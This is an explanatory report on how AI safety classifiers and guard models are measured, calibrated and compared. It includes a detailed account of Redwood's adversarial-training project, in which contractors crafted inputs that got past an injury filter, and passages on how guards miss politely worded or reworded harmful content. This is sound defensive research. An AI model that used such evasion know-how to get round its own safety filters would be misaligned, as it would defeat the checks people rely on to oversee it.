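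Some guards produce few intermediate scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text, one that reasons before giving a verdict and one that gives only a label. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which leaves an operator almost no thresholds to choose from. Holding its false-alarm rate to 1% cut its recall to about a tenth of what it had been. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

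Calibration that works on one set of items may also fail on another. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard model that decided a case only when its confidence passed a threshold and referred the rest to a person or a stronger model. The threshold was set so that the guard decided 80% of cases in the development data. On three benchmarks not used in its training, the version without special calibration training decided only 34% to 42% of cases. An operator who had planned to review 20% of cases would have had to review about 60%.

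A change in the base rate alone also makes probabilities wrong. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p). If a classifier is calibrated at base rate b and the real base rate is b′, then

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items gives a message a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the odds fall to 9 to 99 and the probability to 8%. If 0.01% is harmful, the probability is 0.09%. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless items in the traffic are each of the same kind as in the training data.

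When a classifier's probabilities are inaccurate but it ranks items well, an operator can instead test thresholds on labelled items and pick the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends this for a type of classifier that tends to give extreme probabilities. In Tuzhykov's test of messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score perfectly separated the harmful English messages from the harmless ones, but the rule that turned scores into recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. A better rule would have caught them all with no false alarms on that test.

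### How many tests a low miss rate takes

If the cost of a miss calls for a very low miss rate, somebody has to check that the classifier achieves it. Suppose the classifier catches all n harmful items in a test. If its true miss rate is q and the items are independent, the probability of such a perfect result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect result at least 5% of the time solves

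(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For small q, this gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a classifier misses none of 300 harmful samples, we can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 1%. Drug-safety specialists apply this rule of three to side effects that nobody in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

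*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to public tests that measure how often language models give harmful answers. A model that answers none of 520 harmful prompts may still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 73% chance of completing a 313-prompt test without a failure. To bring that chance below 5%, a test needs about 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100. For a true failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

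Only the harmful items count towards n when we measure a miss rate. Demonstrating a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful exchanges without a miss. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to label 30 million random exchanges to find that many. The operator in the earlier weapons example, who requires a miss rate of 0.01%, would need about 30,000 harmful requests, three times as many as the chatbot receives in a year.

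Developers can write harmful test items instead of waiting for them to occur, but the bound then applies only to items written that way. The items also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of 30 requests provide much less information than 3,000 separate requests, because a classifier that misses one wording of a request is likely to miss others.

The same uncertainty affects false alarms and therefore precision. Tuzhykov's service raised no false alarms on 235 English messages about romance scams, about half of them harmless, so its measured precision was 100% at any base rate. But the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate reached 3.2%. At that rate, and with recall at its lower limit, precision could be as low as 20% at a base rate of 1%.

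When a test finds a few misses, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of miss rates that fit the result. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the interval's limits for rare events. If the test finds no failures, the lower end is zero however risky the model is. Raising it above zero can take an enormous number of samples.

Researchers are therefore looking for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer samples. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), models that look safe answer some requests harmfully only once in 10,000 or more attempts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. If each of six steps follows from the previous one 10% of the time, the final event has a one-in-a-million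 probability, but a few hundred samples per step may be enough to estimate it. Both papers estimate rare outputs of the guarded model. Applying such a method to a classifier's misses would also require a way to recognise cases the classifier nearly misses.

### Redwood's story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood's attempt to reach a very low failure rate on a simple task. A language model received three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth without introducing an injury. Illness and death counted as injuries, as did any harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or cut. The researchers treated each sentence that introduced an injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe, though it would hurt nobody. They chose the task because people without special training could recognise a failure and small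 models could do reasonably well.

The writing model was a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo that the researchers had fine-tuned on fan fiction. The classifier had 304 million parameters, and its training set contained 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt with its continuation. Few random continuations contain an injury, so the researchers searched for ones that probably did, such as passages with the word "sliced" and a weapon but no food. They also counted a snippet as injurious if labellers were unsure about it. In use, the system discarded any sentence that the classifier flagged and generated another, giving up after 100 attempts.

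The researchers then tried adversarial training, finding inputs that the classifier got wrong and adding them to its training data. Hired contractors wrote snippets that described injuries but that the classifier passed, first by hand and later with a tool, and another language model paraphrased some of them. Each new batch replaced the same number of ordinary snippets to keep the training set the same size and the comparison fair.

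Redwood's researchers set the threshold by looking for the lowest one at which the filtered text was still about as good as unfiltered text, rather than by estimating how bad each kind of error would be. Raters compared sentences from the systems with and without filtering, and a preference rate of 50% meant equal quality. The thresholds that passed this check were between 0.17% and 0.21%. If the scores had been calibrated, the final classifier's threshold of 0.18% would be right for an operator who considers a miss about 555 times as bad as a false alarm.

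For the main test, labellers judged 100,033 new snippets and found 2,447 (2.4%) injurious. The table compares the classifiers before and after adversarial training. The precision figures are calculated from the reported error rates.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets | 2 | 2 |
| False-alarm rate | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Precision | 8.9% | 9.3% |
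| Estimated share of injurious sentences after filtering | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Preference for the filtered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The final classifier flagged 2,445 injurious snippets and about 23,900 harmless ones, so around ten out of eleven flags were wrong. These false alarms mattered little here because the system could write another sentence, and raters hardly noticed a difference in quality. A chatbot usually can't replace a user's question with another one. If one in 10,000 exchanges were harmful, a classifier with the same false-alarm rate would flag about 245,000 harmless exchanges out of a million and catch at most 100 harmful ones. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that much of their low failure rate came from being able to set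 such strict thresholds, and that this may not work for open-ended tasks.

Two misses in 2,447 is a miss rate of 0.08%. About 73,700 snippets passed the filter, so roughly one in 37,000 of those was injurious. The estimate for the system in use is 0.0022%, or one in 45,000. It differs because some prompts lead to flagged sentences much more often than others. The system has to try repeatedly on these prompts, and a plain count of the test snippets gives them too little weight. Filtering cut the share of injurious sentences from 2.4% to 0.0022%, a factor of about 1,100.

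These figures are very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for two misses in 2,447 is 0.01% to 0.30%. For the filtered output, Ziegler and colleagues give an interval of 0 to 0.0056%, calculated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. They think this interval is probably too narrow, because the test may by chance have included none of the rare failures that would count heavily in the estimate.

The labels add to the uncertainty. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 snippets, and a third person settled those cases. One of the final classifier's two misses was a line telling a character that he hadn't looked so good last time, which could mean he had been ill, injured or drunk. The other implied that someone had died in the past. If the labellers had judged just one of these differently, the measured miss rate would have halved. An injury that both labellers and the classifier overlooked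 would not appear as a miss.

With so few misses, the test could not have shown a modest improvement from adversarial training. Halving the miss rate would have reduced the expected number of misses from two to one, and a test with one expected miss would still produce two or more about a quarter of the time. The researchers also compared the classifiers at higher thresholds, where there were more misses, and found no meaningful difference.

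### Average and worst-case reliability

After adversarial training, people took about twice as long to find an injurious sentence that got past the classifier, with or without the tool (last two rows of the table). Random sampling and deliberate searching correspond to two meanings of reliability. Average reliability is the miss rate over harmful inputs as they occur in some population, so common inputs count more than rare ones. Worst-case reliability depends on whether any harmful input gets through, however unlikely it is to occur by chance.

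Nobody can check every possible input, so Ziegler and colleagues used the time needed to find a failure as a proxy for worst-case reliability. A person reading filtered sentences at random would have to read about 45,000 to find one injury, but a contractor using the tool found one in 26 minutes. The classifier was therefore reliable on ordinary fan fiction but much less so against someone trying to get past it. Which kind of reliability matters more depends on where the harmful inputs come from. The inputs of a user who stumbles on a harmful topic resemble a random sample, while someone who tries many wordings of a weapons question is searching for the worst case.

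Even without an attacker, a system that writes 100,000 sentences at a failure rate of 0.0022% has an 89% chance of producing at least one that describes an injury. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that training to minimise average error gives little weight to rare inputs. A change in what users ask can make those inputs common.

The time to find a failure is a rough measure, because it depends on who searches and what counts as a success. Contractors mostly found borderline cases, in which the injury was indirect. A researcher using the same tool took about an hour to find a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies. The classifiers with more adversarial training passed fewer of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions. But the snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier versions, which suggests that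 most of its weaknesses predated the additional adversarial training.

Later in 2022, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research judged that the work had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. Random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training had not reduced their rate, and blatant failures remained. After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below even the cautious threshold. The team also regretted the positive tone of its original announcement.

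A follow-up test showed that the system had depended heavily on its low threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier let through more than 99% of held-out snippets that contractors had rewritten with the tool, although most were injurious and it had trained on thousands like them. Redwood attributes this to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team also suspected that part of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' rewrites, which would not help against a different kind of attack.

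Redwood did not rule out that adversarial training could work. The contractors' examples were mostly borderline, so the classifier had little chance to learn from blatant failures, and the team had updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool. The task also made accidental failures easy, because a classifier could miss an injury simply by not understanding the scene. For later experiments, the team proposed using failures that only a sufficiently capable model can produce, such as vivid descriptions of injuries, since a model able to write one should also be able to learn to avoid it.

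## Trained classifiers and general-purpose models on the same test items

Training a language model to detect harmful content usually makes it more accurate than a general-purpose version of the same model, mainly because it raises fewer false alarms. The training doesn't reliably reduce misses, and some of the trained models, called guards, miss far more harmful content than their general-purpose versions do. In the comparison below, the best small guard does about as well as a general-purpose model more than four times its size, so greater size can partly replace special training.

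### Four guards and six general-purpose models

Hu's balanced test sets have about 200 items each. The comparison with guards leaves out one of the seven sets, Ethics, because it covers moral judgements about everyday actions and content-safety guards have a narrower task. The last column of the table gives the average of the two error rates, which equals the share of wrong verdicts on a balanced test.

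| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (mean of six) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 19.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 27.0% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 17.7% |

All four trained classifiers raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model. WildGuard and Aegis also missed fewer harmful items, but Llama Guard 3 missed almost twice as many and ShieldGemma nearly three times as many.

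Llama-3.1-8B distorts the general-purpose average because it flagged 82% of the harmless items in these six sets. Without it, the average false-alarm rate is 23% instead of 33%, and the average miss rate is 20% instead of 18%. Aegis's advantage is then three or four percentage points on each rate.

Llama's false alarms also depended on which letter stood for which answer. The models had to answer "A" to flag an item and "B" to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 3%. For Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B, the swap reversed which kind of error was more common on two of the three test sets Hu checked. Guards answer in the format they learned in training, so this problem probably affects them less. Some of the guards' advantage may therefore come from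 the prompt given to the general-purpose models, which an operator could improve without training anything.

WildGuard and Aegis, the two guards with low miss rates, also had an unfair advantage, because their training data overlaps with the test sets of the same names. In Hu's audit of the labels, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 25 Aegis items. They disagreed with each other on about one item, but each disagreed with the existing labels on four or five. This suggests that a guard trained on similar labels can score well partly by reproducing the labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

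The best general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 9% on the six sets, which average 14.4%. WildGuard's average was lower, at 12.0%, but chance could explain a gap this small with only about 600 harmful and 600 harmless items. Qwen has more than four times as many parameters as WildGuard, so it takes more compute to run on every message.

### The same base model with and without special training

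Comparing each guard with a general-purpose version of its own base model is a fairer way to isolate the effect of training. Meta built Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1, the Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard on Mistral 7B, and Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2. Hu's results for the six sets allow all three comparisons.

| Base model | General-purpose version: false alarms / misses | Guard: false alarms / misses |
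|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% / 9% | 5% / 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 11% | 13% / 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% / 8% | 4% / 50% |

In every pair, the guard raised far fewer false alarms than the general-purpose model, but no guard missed fewer harmful items. WildGuard was the clearest success, with a third of Mistral's false alarms and the same miss rate. Llama Guard 3 made less than half as many errors as Llama on a balanced test, but more of them were misses. ShieldGemma made more errors overall than Gemma.

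ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four, so many of the missed items are ones that Google did not train it to flag. The threshold is another likely reason for the misses. *Safety Reconstructed* reports each guard's F1 at a threshold of 50% and its area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. On one set of responses, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an area of 0.91 but an F1 of only 0.26. It ranked most harmful responses above the harmless ones but gave many of the harmful ones a probability of harm below 50%. A lower threshold would catch many of these responses without retraining.

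General training can also make a model a better detector. Hu tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's written reasoning, without special training in moderation. Across all seven sets, its false-alarm rate was 17%, compared with 85% for the ordinary version, but its miss rate rose from 8% to 21%. Its average error of 19% is close to that of Llama Guard 3, although Llama Guard 3's figure leaves out Ethics.

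### Choosing by cost

The base rate and the relative cost of a miss determine the best model as well as the best threshold. Hu calculates the expected cost per item as

cost = (1 − b)f + b × k × m

where b is the base rate, f the false-alarm rate, m the miss rate and k the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Among the general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-32B was cheapest when both errors were equally bad. OLMo, which rarely flags anything, was cheapest when at most 5% of content was harmful. Gemma-2-9B was cheapest only when harmful content was common and misses were costly.

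Even the model with the fewest errors may not be worth running. If 1% of messages are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, using OLMo would result in the equivalent of 102 errors per 1,000 messages. Letting every message through would result in only 10, all of them missed harmful messages.

The next table shows the formula's results for guards as well, again assuming that 1% of messages are harmful. Each figure expresses the errors made on 1,000 messages as an equivalent number of false alarms.

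| Choice | Miss 10 times as bad | Miss 100 times as bad | Miss 500 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82 | 393 | 1,773 |
| WildGuard | 141 | 239 | 675 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 208 | 286 | 633 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 280 | 349 | 656 |
| Flag everything | 990 | 990 | 990 |

Llama Guard 3 misses a third of harmful items, but it has the lowest weighted error when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. WildGuard has the lowest at 100 times. At 500 times, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B does slightly better than WildGuard because it misses fewer items. These figures assume that harmless messages are as hard to classify as those in the test sets. Ordinary messages are probably easier, which would lower the weighted error of every classifier in the table.

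### Small specialists and larger general-purpose models

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content according to a written policy, with the gpt-oss models they are based on. It also includes gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model OpenAI released in August 2025, and Safety Reasoner, a moderation model the company uses internally.

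| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The first column comes from an internal test in which the model receives several policies at once and has to give the right verdict under each. A model can score low on this test even if it is usually right on each policy. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a score of 46% would mean 86% accuracy on each policy.

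Special training improved both open models on all three tests, by 11 to 14 points on the internal one and by 2.5 to 4 points on the other two. With this training, the 20-billion-parameter model matched or beat gpt-5-thinking on two tests and came within about a point of it on the third. OpenAI found the result surprising given how small the models are.

The internal test probably favours OpenAI's moderation models because the company wrote the policies, labelled the items and trained the models. OpenAI still recommends training a dedicated classifier on labelled examples for more complex risks, but gives no figures comparing the two approaches.

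The evidence on newer general-purpose models is mixed. On all seven sets, Hu found that GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. It made slightly more errors than Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. Larger models may do much better. Judging by their agreement scores in Hu's audit of 150 items, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 matched about 95% and 93% of the labels. If those labels are right, the two models made about half as many errors as WildGuard. But unlike the models in the main test, they received the policy behind each label.

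Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, worked with NVIDIA, the maker of several dedicated guards, to test such guards and the two general-purpose gpt-oss models on the same 7,232 prompts. Its report, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, concludes that no single guard is best for every product, because the choice depends on which error is worse and how much delay users will accept.

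### Reasoning before the verdict

The gpt-oss-safeguard models and gpt-5-thinking write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* tests whether this helps when an operator can accept very few false alarms. For the paper, researchers at Apple and the University of Maryland fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 128,000 safety examples. They compared its verdicts with and without written reasoning on nine safety tests, and did the same for models without special training. DeepSeek-R1 in the table is a 32-billion-parameter version.

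| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, direct | Recall at 1% false alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned for safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Reasoning made the fine-tuned model more accurate but cut its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by almost two thirds. Recall also fell for every other model in the table, whether or not its accuracy improved.

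The table also shows that when Llama 3 answered directly, fine-tuning raised its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 8 points. It then caught as many harmful items as DeepSeek-R1, a model four times its size. Fine-tuning also lowered its accuracy by 3 points, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fine-tuned model.

Reasoning has this effect because it pushes scores towards 0 and 1. The researchers measured this by stopping the reasoning after each word and reading off the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. One harmless prompt asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The probability started at 9% and fell to zero as the model described the request. Then the model wrote that some viewers might be vulnerable to get-rich-quick schemes, and this argument raised the probability to 99%.

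A false alarm with a score of 99% is hard to separate from a correct flag with the same score. To bring false alarms down to 1%, an operator has to set the threshold above most of these mistakes, and then many harmful items are missed too. When a model answers directly, more of its mistakes have middling scores, so a higher threshold can remove them with a smaller loss of recall.

The researchers also averaged the rising probability over many false alarms. This is weaker evidence, because a case counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends above 50%, so the average was likely to rise. The distribution of scores over all items is more convincing, because with reasoning the scores of harmless items reached much further into the high range, even for models that had become more accurate.

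Wrong labels may also have lowered recall with and without reasoning. Suppose 3% of the items labelled harmless are in fact harmful, and a perfect classifier scores every harmful item above every harmless one, with the harmful items in random order. To keep its measured false-alarm rate at 1%, it could flag only a third of the harmful items. Label errors can explain some of the low recall in the table, but they don't readily explain why the same model does worse on the same items after reasoning.

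Two remedies helped. Telling QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false-alarm rate, though answering directly still worked better. The second remedy was to average the scores from a direct answer and a reasoned one. The researchers tested this on a different task, checking whether source documents support an answer. QwQ's recall was 51.8% when it answered directly, 39.2% with reasoning and 58.0% with the average. Averaging also kept the accuracy gained from reasoning, but it requires running the model twice for each item.

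OpenAI's F1 scores don't show how much harmful content gpt-oss-safeguard would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### How much trained guards differ

Models specially trained as guards vary widely in quality. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 items, 55% of them harmful. The best, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, caught 83.97% of the harmful items, while MetaHateBERT, a small hate speech classifier, caught 16%. The correlation between a guard's size and the share of harmful items it caught was weak and could easily be due to chance.

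Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall, which favours guards that flag many items. The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from the paper's recall and precision figures.

| Guard | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as harmful | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as harmless | 53% | 7% |
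| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 75% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and ranks first by recall only if this label counts as harmful. With that setting, it also flags nearly half of the harmless items. If "controversial" counts as harmless, Qwen3Guard has about the same false-alarm rate as gpt-oss-safeguard and catches almost twice as many harmful items (47% against 25%). This comparison is better evidence of its quality than the recall ranking.

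The labels are a weakness of this test. All the harmless items, and most of the harmful ones, come from a collection of web text that an automated tool had scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted an item as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. Raising that cut-off to 0.7 increases Qwen3Guard's recall to 92%, and lowering it to 0.3 reduces recall to 71%, although the model's verdicts stay the same. Each score also averages the toxicity of a prompt and the text that followed it, but the guards received only the prompt, so some may have been marked wrong for missing toxicity in the text that followed.

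The choice of test can affect measured performance more than the choice of guard. WildGuard had a false-alarm rate of 13% and a miss rate of 11% in Hu's comparison, but 33% and 26% here. Similarly, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 80% on ToxicChat in OpenAI's test and 38% in this one, which used a different policy and different labels. A guard's published error rate is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on an operator's own traffic, even when the content is familiar.

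Most of these comparisons test how well guards classify prompts. When classifying responses, some guards rely too much on the prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* paired 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and instructed guards to classify only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for prompts and responses, showed no increase. A guard that reacts mostly to the prompt provides little independent evidence about the response, although flagging a polite refusal does little harm if the user gets another refusal instead.

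### Overconfidence and human review

The guards in Hu's comparison were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with calibration errors of 8% to 18% against an average of 21%. Temperature scaling can remove this advantage. It cut the error of five of the six general-purpose models to between 3.5% and 5.1%, below that of all four guards as released, and the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 37% to 12%. Special training therefore isn't necessary for usable probabilities, though an operator could apply the same correction to a guard.

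The correction works best when new items resemble those used to fit it. Hu fitted each constant on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. In tests by Liu and colleagues, WildGuard's calibration error on prompts ranged from 4% on one dataset to 34% on another. A single constant is unlikely to suit both, because the scores need almost no change on the first and a sharp reduction on the second.

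Temperature scaling also leaves a model's bias towards one verdict in place. Llama's calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged nearly everything. Contextual calibration measures this bias on an input with no content and adjusts the scores to cancel it. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change the verdicts. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration worked well for prompts and needed no labelled examples, while temperature scaling worked better for responses.

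A model can also state its confidence as a number in its answer. Hu found these numbers better calibrated than the probabilities computed from the model's output, but worse at ranking its errors. *Reasoning's Razor* found them much worse at strict thresholds. When QwQ-32B answered directly, its recall at 1% false alarms was 31% with computed probabilities and 10% with stated confidence. On five of the nine tests, stated confidence gave a recall of zero. Models tend to state only a few values, so many items share the same score and no threshold can separate them.

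Ranking also determines how much human review helps. The next table, calculated from Hu's results, shows the share of each model's errors that reviewers would correct by taking over its least confident items, assuming reviewers are always right. Reviewing a random 20% or 50% of items would correct the same share of errors on average.

| Model | Error rate without review | Errors corrected by reviewing 20% of items | Errors corrected by reviewing 50% |
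|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14% | 57% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 42% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 34% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32% | 28% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 25% | 64% |

Reviewing the 20% of items on which a model was least confident helped the most accurate model most. For OLMo and Llama, this was only slightly better than reviewing items at random, so review can't easily make up for a poor classifier. Among the guard models, WildGuard's confidence scores were best at ranking errors for review. Averaged over all possible amounts of review, its error rate on unreviewed items was 6.9%, compared with 17.4% for ShieldGemma. Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, had a rate of 4.8%, so special training doesn't guarantee better ranking either, though its figure covers all seven test sets.

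A service with a million messages a day would need 200,000 reviews a day to check 20% of them. With fewer reviews, it could check only the least confident verdicts and would miss mistakes made with higher confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* measured log loss, which penalises a guard heavily for giving the correct label a probability near zero. Llama Guard 4's log loss was more than three times that of Llama Guard 3, although its average calibration error was only a third higher. Some of its mistakes must therefore have been extremely confident, and reviewers who started with the least confident verdicts would reach those mistakes last.

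## Content and settings the classifier was not trained on

A classifier learns whichever features separate the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. Some of these features make the content harmful, such as the steps for building a weapon. Others, such as a particular word, tone or format, are common in the harmful examples but harmless in themselves. The classifier may therefore miss harmful content that lacks the second kind of feature and flag harmless content that has it.

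Suppose the word "bomb" appears in 90% of the harmful training examples and 2% of the harmless ones. A classifier that flags every text containing the word misses 10% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, and its error rates will be about the same on a test set from the same source. An operator then uses it on a forum where people discuss bath bombs and war films, and where most people who want explosives write "device" instead. If "bomb" appears in 30% of the harmful posts and 40% of the harmless ones, the same classifier misses 70% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 40% of the harmless ones. Real classifiers combine thousands of features, so shortcuts like this one are harder to find.

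### Sentiment classifiers and negation

The problem is easy to see in sentiment classifiers because anyone can tell whether their answers are right. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. CheckList tests one ability at a time with many short sentences built from templates. They used it to test commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had fine-tuned on film reviews. The table gives the share of sentences each system got wrong.

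| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 19% | 54% | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% | 7% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 30% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 97% | 91% | 82% | 55% | 55% |
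| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41% | 37% | 42% | 19% | 11% |

A classifier that relies mainly on positive and negative words will fail on such sentences, because it counts "awful" as negative even if "but it wasn't" follows. The standard test did not reveal this weakness. BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the film reviews that contained a negation, probably because a real review has other words that reveal the verdict. The templates remove those clues, so failure rates on them show reliance on positive and negative words, but don't estimate how often a system errs on ordinary reviews.

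BERT had also learned to associate some groups of people with negative sentiment. It rated neutral sentences like "I am a black woman" as negative when the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and as positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". A guard that had learned similar associations would flag harmless text because it mentioned certain groups.

Larger models have reduced these failures but not removed them. *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* (2023) found that ChatGPT handled negation and speculation more robustly than a fine-tuned BERT. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) found that negation still caused consistent failures in two small fine-tuned classifiers that scored over 90% on the standard test.

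In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made small changes to test items for six tasks, including sentiment analysis, and counted how often a model was right on one version and wrong on the other. Large language models did better than small fine-tuned ones. Natural rewording harmed performance more than changes in spelling or punctuation did, and negation was especially damaging. Larger models were more robust only to superficial changes. On some tasks, reasoning models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were less robust than models that answer directly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 struggled with negation when answering questions, which is a different task from classifying sentiment.

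### What tone and topic reveal about harm

Tone is useful evidence when it is part of the harm, as in threats and insults, but it is weak evidence of whether information is dangerous. If the harmful examples in a training set are mostly abusive, a classifier can do well on similar test items by detecting abuse. Such a classifier will pass a polite explanation of how to get into someone else's bank account and flag a harmless complaint about a landlord that is full of swearing.

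Topic can mislead a classifier in the same way. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a blog post by the biology software company LatchBio, tests six guards on 33 biology requests with a dangerous purpose and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the dangerous requests but also flagged 55% of the routine tasks. Nemotron, NVIDIA's guard, caught 9% of the dangerous requests and flagged 12% of the routine tasks. Four of the routine tasks were flagged by five of the six guards. All four were defensive or basic research, but each was built around a disease or its cause.

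The categories that Llama Guard 4 assigned fit this explanation. It applied its category for weapons of mass destruction to 34 routine tasks and only three dangerous ones. It flagged most of the dangerous requests it caught as abuse of code-running tools, perhaps because they contained scripts or data files. Many inputs also had an unfamiliar format, with long genetic sequences, and WildGuard sometimes responded to these with repetitive text instead of a verdict. The percentages are rough because there were only 73 tasks, but the mismatch between categories and content suggests that some correct flags were accidental.

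A guard meant to judge responses can learn to judge requests instead if harmful responses in its training data nearly always follow harmful requests. This may be why some guards in *Safety Reconstructed* flagged safe responses much more often after an unsafe prompt.

### Differences between domains

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains, including social media, finance and computer code. It drew over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, such as company codes of conduct and data-protection law. Language models then wrote texts that broke each rule and safe texts on the same topic, so that a guard couldn't separate the two by topic alone.

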